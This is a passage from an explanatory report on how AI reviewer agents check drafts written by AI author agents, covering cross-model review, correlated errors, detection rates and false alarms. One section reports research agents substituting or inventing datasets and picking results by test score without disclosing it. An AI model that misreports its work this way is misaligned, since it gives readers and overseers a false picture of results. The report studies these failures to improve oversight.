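Giving reviewers different tasks may do more to make them independent. Song had three models audit two software libraries for security flaws, each from the standpoint of an attacker, a defender and a system architect. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of findings they shared by the number of distinct findings in the two combined. The overlap averaged 22.8% when the same model took two different roles and 15.2% when two different models took the same role. Changing the role therefore changed the findings a good deal, but changing the model changed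 them more. Nobody checked which findings were real flaws, so some of the low overlap may come from reviewers inventing different problems.

Song's own manuscript is a less formal example. A fresh session reviewed the draft of the first paper and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. A later session, told to concentrate on the references, found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The first published version still credited Tsui's paper with two figures it doesn't contain. Song removed them in the second version, after checking every citation against its source. Whatever its role, a reviewer that has only the manuscript can't see that a cited paper lacks a number.

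### Bringing in a different model

GPT-5.4 had the highest score in Song's main experiment, 32.3%, but its lead over Claude in a fresh session wasn't significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the request scored 24.0%, lower than Claude's single review of its own work. So an outside model isn't automatically a better reviewer.

The ranking reversed between code and tutorials, which the averages don't show. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7% and the best outside reviewer 37.2%. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and the best outside reviewer 42.1%, and all six outside arrangements beat all four of Claude's. Song suggests that a model understands its own style of programming, while an outsider has different expectations of a document. This explanation is a guess, and each category contains only ten texts. The attention explainer is a document, so the result favours an outside reviewer for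 it.

Song also ran a test on news, in which Claude analysed 12 articles rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and reviewers then looked for 43 errors drawn from PolitiFact's analyses. Over three reviews of each article, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors, Claude in fresh sessions 55.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 51.2%. Precision was between 12.7% and 15.5% for all three, so about six in seven objections matched no error on PolitiFact's list. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86.0%, but that total pools six reviews per article, so it isn't directly comparable with either model's result from three. The sample of 12 articles from one source is also too small to settle much.

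The main argument for an outside model is that its review and one by Claude together find more errors than two reviews by Claude. In the main experiment, a fresh-session review by Claude and a review by GPT-5.4, both without the request, found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference. However, Song used the first run of each arrangement for this comparison, and Claude's first run was its best. It found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29. Across all runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the best total only to 58.0%.

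The mixed pair may have won because GPT-5.4 is a stronger reviewer. On its own, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in that run, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews tests this. On the 29 texts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that could easily be chance. Song also reanalysed older results from another benchmark, where a mixed pair and two reviews by the same model found about the same share of errors.

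A July 2026 experiment on programming shows how much the reviewer's ability matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for the same 116 problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, and could rewrite them but not run them. The table shows the share of programs that passed the tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
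|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's worse, so a reviewer doesn't help merely by being a different model from the author. Even after Claude's review, GPT-5.5's programs passed slightly less often than Claude's unreviewed ones. A team with access to both models could have asked Claude to write the code and skipped the review.

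Xiang and colleagues also cover mistakes that a model makes unknowingly, which Song's design leaves out. Claude planted Song's errors, and a model has to know that the truth is "Anthropic" to plant "OpenAI" in its place, whereas an author agent that writes "linearly" in earnest doesn't know that it's wrong. A same-model reviewer is most likely to share these unknowing mistakes with the author, so planted errors probably make same-model review look better than it is.

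The errors in the programming experiment were the models' own. GPT-5.5 failed 33 problems when working alone. It repaired 21 of them when it reviewed its own work in a separate call, and Claude repaired 26. Sharing a model with the author evidently doesn't stop a reviewer from catching most of the author's mistakes, at least in code, where the reviewer can trace what each line does. Claude failed only ten problems. GPT-5.5 has different weights but repaired three of them, the same number as Claude, though a sample this small could have hidden a real difference.

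An older experiment comes closer to separating the benefit of using different models from the benefit of using a stronger one, because its two models were about equally strong. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAMM-REFINE*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether sentences in a summary agreed with the source text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful sentences accepted and the share of unfaithful ones caught. When two copies of one model read each other's answers and revised their own, they did no better than a single copy, apart from a gain of 0.4 points for GPT-4o on one of the two datasets. A pair with one copy of each model scored 74.3% and 80.2% on the two datasets, compared with 72.7% and 77.7% for the better model alone. A gain of about two points on some 320 sentences per dataset is small, and both models are now several generations old, but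 the result suggests that using different models has some value of its own.

### Errors that models share

Researchers measure correlated errors by counting how often two models get the same question wrong, or how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The second measure is especially relevant to review, because a reviewer agent can catch an error even if its own answer is also wrong. If the explainer dates the transformer to 2016 and the reviewer would say 2018, the reviewer objects and somebody looks up the date, but the error passes if the reviewer would also say 2016.

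*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

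A simple model shows what this does to a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer agent answers each question itself and objects whenever its answer differs from the author's. Let *a* be its accuracy on the questions that the author got wrong, and *s* the probability that it gives the same wrong answer when it errs too. It misses an error only if it is wrong in the same way, so

recall = 1 − (1 − *a*) × *s*.

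If the reviewer agent gets half of those questions right and *s* is 60%, its recall is 70%. With *s* at the chance level of a third, recall would be 83%. The extra shared wrong answers nearly double the number of errors that pass review.

Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they had one model grade another's answers. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own developer.

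Using models from different developers removed only part of the correlation in errors. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs did, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. On the second leaderboard, the differences were 6.6 points for sharing a company and 1.4 for accuracy. On both, the pairs that agreed most on wrong answers tended to be pairs of accurate models. One plausible reason is that strong models no longer make easily avoided mistakes, so their remaining errors are on questions where a wrong answer looks very convincing.

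Several papers find the same pattern in other settings. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence, though there were only 12 such answers. If this holds up, a designer can't use confidence to identify the errors that two models share.

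Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that models that write alike share more errors. They measured how alike each pair of 38 models wrote by compressing the two sets of answers together, since texts with similar patterns compress well as one file. They then counted the pair's shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks and subtracted the number expected from the pair's error rates and from how strongly each question drew wrong answers from the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most alike fifth of pairs scored 0.167 and the least alike fifth 0.086. Picking a reviewer that writes very differently from the author may therefore roughly halve the shared errors beyond those expected, but this is a correlation and nobody has tried it as a way to choose reviewers. The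 subtraction also leaves out errors that nearly all the models make, and a reviewer that makes the same errors would miss them.

### Strong models and weak ones

The link between accuracy and shared errors has persisted in much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Among the six frontier models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07.

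This gives a designer an awkward choice, which some arithmetic makes visible. If two judges err with probabilities *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

P(both err) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

If a frontier model errs on 8% of 1,000 verdicts, 80 are wrong. A second frontier model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first model's, repeats about 48 of those mistakes and disputes the other 32, along with about 32 correct verdicts. A small open model, which erred 34% of the time in this test, repeats only about 36 of the mistakes and disputes the other 44, but it also disputes about 304 correct verdicts. The small model catches more of the errors, but they are hard to find among its false alarms. These numbers are rough because they come from putting averages into the formula, but they show why neither accuracy nor difference from the author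 is enough on its own for choosing a reviewer.

Adding more judges doesn't get around the problem. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For the three frontier judges, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Kohli counted the majority view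 of 100 people as correct and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

### What two reviewers both miss

Song's counts allow the same analysis for review itself. The counts come from Claude's first fresh-session run and GPT-5.4's first run without the request.

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
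| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

If the reviews were independent, GPT-5.4 would find the same share of the errors Claude found as of the errors Claude missed. Both would then find 56 × 64/150 ≈ 24 of the same errors. Together they would find 56 + 64 − 24 = 96 of the 150 errors and miss 94 × 86/150 ≈ 54. In fact, both found 35 of the same errors, and together they found 85 and missed 65.

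GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors that Claude had found (62.5%), but only 29 of the 94 that Claude had missed (31%). Its overall recall of 42.7% therefore overstates how much it adds as a second reviewer after Claude. In the earlier example with 50 false claims, one reviewer with Claude's recall would let 31 through, this pair would let 22 through, and two independent reviewers with the same two recall rates would let 18 through.

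The same calculation helps show whether GPT-5.4 found so many additional errors because it is different from Claude or because it is good at finding errors, which Song couldn't determine. Its 29 additional errors are about 72% of the 40 that an independent reviewer with 64 finds would have added. A second Claude session added only eight. Claude's other two runs found 37 and 29 errors, and independent reviewers with those totals would have added about 23 and 18, so the second session added between a third and a half of what an independent reviewer would have. Even relative to its total finds, then, GPT-5.4 found more new errors than the second Claude session. The comparison uses one pairing of each kind, and a favourable one, so it supports the direction of the difference better than its size.

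Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar ranking for programs. They used code written by twelve models for 224 problems and combined three versions of each program by voting on their outputs. Voting achieved 43% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the versions came from one model.

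### Why a different model still falls short

Models from different developers differ in training data and tuning, so one may catch an error that the other misses. But these differences don't make them independent, and engineers found the same problem with human programmers long before language models existed. In the 1970s, Chen and Avizienis proposed having several teams write the same program separately and combining the results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the best-known test of the idea, by Knight and Leveson in 1986. Among the 24 versions that failed at all, failures coincided significantly more often than independence would predict. Later theorists pointed to the programmers' shared training and to the specification itself, which can lead separate teams to make the same mistakes. Combining versions can still improve reliability, but engineers can't calculate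 the benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

Reviewers can miss some of the same errors without sharing any belief, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that half the errors in a text are easy and half hard, and that each of two unrelated reviewers finds 70% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. Each then has a recall of 42.5%. If their misses were statistically independent, they would jointly miss about 50 errors out of 150. Instead they jointly miss about 61, nearly all of them hard. Differences in difficulty could in principle account for most of Song's 65 joint misses.

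The studies of judges suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Kohli estimated each item's difficulty from how much people disagreed about it, and this accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in the main test. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the failures of the small open models, and accounting for it hardly changed the correlation between frontier models on the main dataset. Some doubt remains, because an item can be hard for frontier models in a way that neither measure captures.

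The cause matters to a publisher because it determines the remedy. A third model that learned from the same pages won't correct a misconception the first two share, and no number of models can find an error that the draft gives no sign of. Both cases need new evidence, such as a calculation or a results file. Kwon cites an experiment in which several models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks against independent sources approved 22.9%. A review by one model with a second source may therefore be more independent of the author than a review by two models that read the same draft.

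## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

The second premise is that the reviewer agent can detect an error from the material it receives. A careful reviewer can find an error that contradicts another sentence in the draft, but some errors can't be detected from the draft alone. The table sorts errors by the evidence a reviewer needs and gives an invented example of each from the attention explainer.

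| What the reviewer needs | A mistake in the explainer |
|---|---|
| The draft | The introduction has the computation growing quadratically, and the conclusion has it growing linearly |
| The cited source | The explainer cites a paper for the claim that a linear variant is as accurate as standard attention, but the paper found this only for short texts |
| A calculation or a run of the code | The explainer puts attention's share of a model's work at 40%, and the correct figure is 4% |
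| The record of the work | The explainer reports a timing test of five runs, but the log shows twelve, of which the author agent kept the five that suited its claim |
| Knowledge of what should be there | The explainer gives a running time without naming the hardware |

Where an error belongs in the table also depends on the reviewer. A model familiar with the paper on the linear variant can spot the dropped qualification from memory, but other models have to open the paper.

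### What a reviewer can find in the draft alone

Song planted five errors in every text, each of a different type. The table shows the share of errors that Claude found in fresh sessions, where it saw only the text, and the share that GPT-5.4 found when it also had the original request.

| Type of error | Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 48% | 58% |
| Internal contradictions | 37% | 53% |
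| Missing context | 13% | 26% |
| Missing recovery steps | 19% | 34% |
| Missing functions | 19% | 21% |

Each rate is based on only 30 planted errors, and Song didn't test whether the differences between error types were significant. Still, both models found more of the false or contradictory statements than of the omissions.

A model misses many contradictions even when both claims are in front of it. Finding a contradiction means comparing two claims, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of claims. A text with 20 claims has 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs, and the city-scene paper with 116 claims has 6,670.

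An August 2026 audit of models reviewing research manuscripts fits this explanation. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had a language model propose edits that introduced errors into 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference. This produced 145 errors, each checked to make sure a reviewer could detect it. Every edit changed one passage and left the evidence that contradicted the change in place. For example, one type of edit changed "a 2.25× speed-up" in the abstract to "a 2.5× speed-up" while the results still gave 2.25. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the manuscripts with and without their figures.

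Without figures, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and Qwen found 28%. A typical one was "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", which contradicts itself because a significant result usually needs a *p*-value below 0.05. Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numbers in the abstract or introduction that contradicted the results, and Qwen found 1%. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising.

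The odds of detecting an error were about 1.5 times as high with text alone as with text and figures, yet both models gave higher review scores when they had the figures. Neither model reliably checked any visual error against its figure. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the model hadn't received, so a comment on a figure is poor evidence that the reviewer looked at one.

Alharbi also tested a prompt that told the models to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and to check each statement about a figure against the image. Detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2% across both models, a large gain for a small change to the prompt, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. Both models were well behind the best available by 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of what the best reviewers can do. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged the reviews,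 which may have raised its own score, although a person who rechecked 63 of the judgments agreed with 92.1% of them.

Newer models do much better at comparing numbers. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They split each paper's errors among three copies, with at most four in each. The table covers four of their twelve reviewers, all given detailed instructions. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines models from three developers. Each cell gives the astrophysics figure first, then the machine learning figure.

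| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one call | 21% / 58% | 79% / 84% | 55% / 78% | 58% / 69% |
| GPT-5.5, one call | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% |
| Claude Code | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% |
| Skepthical | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% |

Numerical errors ranged from a changed second decimal in the abstract to percentages that added up to more than 100. "General" errors ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the paper. Most of these rates have a margin of error of roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, so small differences between reviewers could be due to chance.

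Detailed instructions helped mainly the weaker reviewers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 37.3% with the detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 improved only from 60.5% to 61.3%. Training a model to write like a referee doesn't seem to be enough to make it good at finding errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found 1.1% of the errors in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning.

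A reviewer can also notice an error and fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing system that found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, the best result in the comparison. The system had identified some of the missed errors in its log but left them out of the final review. Copying every unresolved doubt from the log into the review would fix this problem but make the review longer.

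### What only the cited source reveals

In astrophysics, three of the four reviewers in the table found only 18% to 27% of the citation errors. These errors included a quoted value that was slightly off, a method credited to the wrong work, and a cited conclusion that had been reversed. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers, but its logs show that it never did. Skepthical, the only one of the twelve systems that has to read the cited papers before giving a verdict, found 47%.

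The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where Skepthical found 53% and the other three found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues offer two reasons. A reviewer with general knowledge of the field could detect 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better, since they caught more of the errors that should have required opening the source.

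A reviewer agent working from memory would probably notice if the attention explainer credited the transformer to the wrong paper. It is less likely to remember that an obscure paper on a linear variant tested only short texts. The agent may not know whether its memory of a particular paper is reliable. A designer can avoid relying on that judgment by having the program fetch every cited source and requiring the reviewer to quote the passage that supports the claim.

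Invented references are easier to catch, because a search for the title should find nothing. But a search can also fail because the work is behind a paywall or missing from the index, so the fair verdict is "cannot tell" until someone has looked further. It is harder to notice when a sentence omits a qualification found in its source, because the reference is real and most of the sentence matches it.

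Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors even though it uses a model that reads cited sources. One possible reason is that it checks only the statements it rates as important, so a misquotation in a minor sentence may never reach that model.

### What needs a calculation or a run of the code

The explainer's claim that attention accounts for 40% of a model's work has a misplaced decimal point, but nothing else in the explainer contradicts it, and "about 40%" looks as plausible as "about 4%". To find the error, the reviewer has to count the multiplications, as in the earlier check of the timing test, which put the share at about 4% for a text of 1,000 tokens.

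Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same detailed instructions with and without computer tools to measure how much the tools helped. In astrophysics papers, the tools raised detection of numerical errors from 79% to 91% and of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. Detection did not change significantly in machine learning papers, which had fewer statements that could be checked by calculation.

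Tools help a reviewing agent only if it uses them. When Claude Code received only the one-sentence request for a referee report, it read the paper and replied without writing any scripts. It found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors, while the same model found 36.7% in one call without tools. With the detailed instructions, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61.0%.

Some mathematical claims need a proof or a counterexample rather than a calculation. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones. In one functional analysis paper, a single call to Gemini accepted a false claim about a class of maps, but the full system constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem. A counterexample is about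 the best objection an author agent can get, because the agent can check it without trusting the reviewer. Many mathematical objections are much less reliable, and the section "When the reviewer is wrong" covers false alarms.

Recalculating the results tests only whether the numbers follow from one another. It won't catch measurements that the author agent invented but averaged correctly.

### What only the record of the work reveals

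Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a research project and write the paper, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. The systems had to develop a method for deciding whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. The researchers invented this task so that it couldn't have appeared in the systems' training data.

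To test for cheating, the researchers secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test sequences. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Each system did 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of its runs.

The system hadn't looked at the test answers, but the code and logs showed that in these runs it had often used part of the data or a dataset it had generated itself, sometimes without saying so in the finished paper. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run and invented a dataset in another, and neither paper disclosed it. A reviewer reading such a paper sees an excellent score and a consistent account of the method, so it has no reason to suspect that the score comes from different data.

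NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* treats the findings as a question of honesty. Luo and colleagues say the systems substituted data because their internal feedback favours quick experiments with high scores. Whatever the cause, a reader would form the same false belief about the result.

Selective reporting is even harder to see in a finished paper, since every number in it can be accurate. Suppose an author agent tests 20 methods on 1,000 examples each, and every method has a true accuracy of 70%. By luck alone, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 72.7%. A paper that reports only this method and its score makes the method look better than it is.

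Luo and colleagues tested for this by giving each system's selection step five candidate experiments. At first, the candidate with the best training and validation results also had the best test result, and The AI Scientist v2 chose it in 82.0% of 200 trials. The researchers then reversed the test results and changed nothing else. The system now chose that candidate in 31.5% of trials, and the one with the worst training and validation results in 49.0%, up from zero. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. Both systems were therefore choosing what to report partly by test score, which should serve only as a final check.

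To test whether a reviewer could catch such problems, the researchers then assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws, including training on test data and selective reporting. Half of the projects in each set had the flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Evidence | Flawed projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
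|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

By the odds formula from the first section, approval based on the paper multiplies the odds that a project is sound by 0.557/0.530, or about 1.05, which makes it very weak evidence. With the logs and code, the multiplier is 0.700/0.217, or about 3.2.

These results are for a 2025 model, and a stronger one might do better with either kind of evidence. Some of the flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand and edited the logs to match. The test also can't cover what a system leaves out of its log, since the auditor would have nothing to find.

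Systems other than the two older ones also substitute data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested seven models in 33 research scenarios and found an overall problem rate of 34.2%. In one category of problem, the model's output states that data have been combined or reconciled, but nobody can trace the reported figures to the source. Because the scenarios were designed to elicit misconduct, the rate in ordinary work may be much lower.

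A gate that traces every value to a recorded origin, like EviGraph's, would block a value with no such origin. But if an author agent generates a dataset and computes its results from it, those results do trace back to a real file. So the reviewer also has to check that this file is the data the project was supposed to use.

### What is missing from the draft

A claim-by-claim review can miss omissions because it starts with a list of the claims in the draft. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to know what a text of this kind should contain and notice what the draft leaves out.

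Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main measure. GPT-5.5 then found 71 of the errors, the most of any system, and all 11 configurations combined found 93.

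The seven errors that nobody found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the study's preregistration (a plan published before the data come in) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No reviewer asked about the missing information, although without it a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and kept the favourable ones.

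Running the same model three times didn't reveal additional errors, but different systems found different ones. GPT-5.5 may have succeeded partly because it made so many comments, 512 on the ten papers. Litvak didn't measure how many of those comments were correct, and checked only some of the errors and matches by hand.

Song's detection rates for missing material were also low. GPT-5.4 found only 21% of these errors, even though it had the original request, which might have helped it notice a function that the program lacked. Claude found 19% without the request. Part of the difficulty may come from how models process text. Litvak cites an experiment in which models had both the original and the shortened version of a document and still did badly at naming the deleted parts.

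A checklist may help reviewers notice omissions, because they have to look for each item on it. For a timing test, the items could be the model, the hardware, the length of the text and the number of runs. If the explainer doesn't name the hardware, the reviewer can report that specific omission. But a text would still pass if it left out something the checklist's designer hadn't thought of.

### Planted errors and natural ones

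Most of these detection rates come from planted errors, but a publisher needs to know how well reviewers catch the errors that author agents actually make. These natural errors aren't always harder to find. In *Good Parenting is all you need* (Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi, 2024), seven models wrote blog posts and reviewed one another's, for a total of 4,900 runs. The stronger reviewers caught almost every fabrication the models had produced, and Llama 3 70B caught 98%.

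The test was much easier than reviewing an ordinary draft. All the posts answered the same request, to write about a Danish artist called Flipfloppidy, who doesn't exist. The reviewers had instructions to look for fabrications, and they could catch the error just by doubting that the artist was real. There were no accurate posts about real artists for comparison, so a reviewer that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. In the attention explainer, the reviewer has to find one false claim among nineteen true ones.

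A year later, a test using naturally occurring errors in scientific papers produced very different results. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 author-acknowledged errors from 83 published papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. Results varied greatly with the kind of evidence. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

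Jayaram and colleagues repeated part of this test in 2026, using 29 errors in equations and proofs. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and Google's full system found 89.7%. The scores aren't comparable with the 2025 result, because the set was narrower and the grader accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error. The flawed papers' retractions and corrections are also public, so a newer model may have been trained on some of them, and a system that can search the web could find them.

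Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested in the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues. With detailed instructions, it found 45% of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics and 62% in machine learning. Its 55% rate for natural errors falls between these, but the fields, prompts and graders all differ between the two studies, so the similarity may be luck. With the one-sentence request, it found only 2% and 11% of the planted errors, so how someone asks for the review seems to matter at least as much as whether the errors are planted.

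People made these natural errors, and the sample favours errors that people can detect, since somebody had to notice them first. An author agent's own errors may have features that planted ones don't reproduce, such as consistency. Alharbi's edits changed one passage and left contradicting evidence elsewhere, but an author agent that treats attention as linear will probably do so in the introduction, the body and the conclusion, leaving no contradiction for a reviewer to find.

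Planted errors can also be too uniform. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared bugs written by models with those of real students. About two thirds of the models' bugs were faults in conditions or boundaries, such as a loop that stops one step early. The students' bugs were more varied, and 28.3% fitted none of the named categories. Human raters found the artificial bugs more plausible than the real ones, so plausibility is weak evidence that a planted error is typical.

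A reviewer that catches planted errors may still miss real ones, even when the two kinds closely match. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a program reproduced nearly all the kinds of mistakes a model made in multiplication, but training on these artificial mistakes did not teach models to correct their own. The experiment was about training rather than reviewing, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

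The mix of errors matters as well. If a share *w*ₖ of the errors is of type *k*, and the reviewer finds a share *r*ₖ of that type, then

overall recall = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ.

Song planted equal numbers of each error type, and Claude in a fresh session caught about 27% of them overall. At the same detection rates for each type, it would catch 42.5% if half of an author agent's errors were factual and half were contradictions, but 16% if half were missing context and half were missing functions. Litvak also planted errors evenly across categories, and notes that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers.

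A direct test would have the same reviewer look for planted errors and the author agent's own errors in the same drafts. None of these experiments does that for factual writing. Until someone does, planted errors are useful for finding what a reviewer can't see, such as a figure or an omission, and for comparing two reviewers on the same material. To estimate how many errors reach readers, a publisher would do better to have people check a random sample of approved drafts against the sources and logs.

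## When the reviewer is wrong

Suppose the attention explainer now states, correctly, that the computation of standard attention grows quadratically. A new reviewer agent objects that modern implementations are linear. It has confused computation with memory. Some implementations need only linear memory, but they still compare every token with every other. If the author agent accepts the objection, it reintroduces the error that an earlier round removed. The third premise, that the system handles objections in a way that removes more errors than it adds, therefore depends on how many false alarms reviewers raise and how well author agents resist them.

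### Where false alarms come from

A reviewer agent may mistake anything newer than its training data for a fabrication. In Song's cross-model experiment, the outside reviewers raised 1,995 objections that matched no planted error. Song classed 187 of them (9.4%) as the reviewer's own bias, and in 136 of those the reviewer said that a real tool or feature didn't exist. These numbers are rough, because a program sorted the objections by keyword and nobody validated the result. The remaining objections, more than 90%, are unexplained, and some may point to real flaws that nobody planted.

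Tests of older models as fact-checkers show how large the effect of a training cutoff can be. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was 70.07% accurate on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% accurate on claims from after 2025. In *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. A web search would settle most objections caused by a cutoff, but a model that is confident a tool doesn't exist is unlikely to run one. The designer can make the search compulsory for every such objection.

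Reviewers can also be wrong because they misread a claim. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a claim that the weight of a fetus as estimated by ultrasound is a modifiable risk factor for caesarean delivery. Two models accepted it. A GPT model rejected it, reasoning that nobody can modify a fetus's actual weight, but the claim was about the estimate, which can influence doctors' decisions.

Some false alarms come from how the designer asks for the review. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program, and asked whether each program met the requirement. The models often rejected correct programs. They misjudged programs more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version than when it asked only for yes or no. Requiring evidence with every objection may therefore make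 reviews less accurate, but it is still worthwhile if somebody will check the evidence, because an unexplained "no" gives the author agent nothing to check.

Asking for another review has a similar effect. Song describes a program in which the first review found three real errors and the second added seven objections, only one of which was valid. The other six included speculative worries about performance, suggestions about style and hypothetical cases. When reviewers could also read the author's answers to their questions, some began to review the answers instead of the text. In a small pilot, telling them not to do this reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per text.

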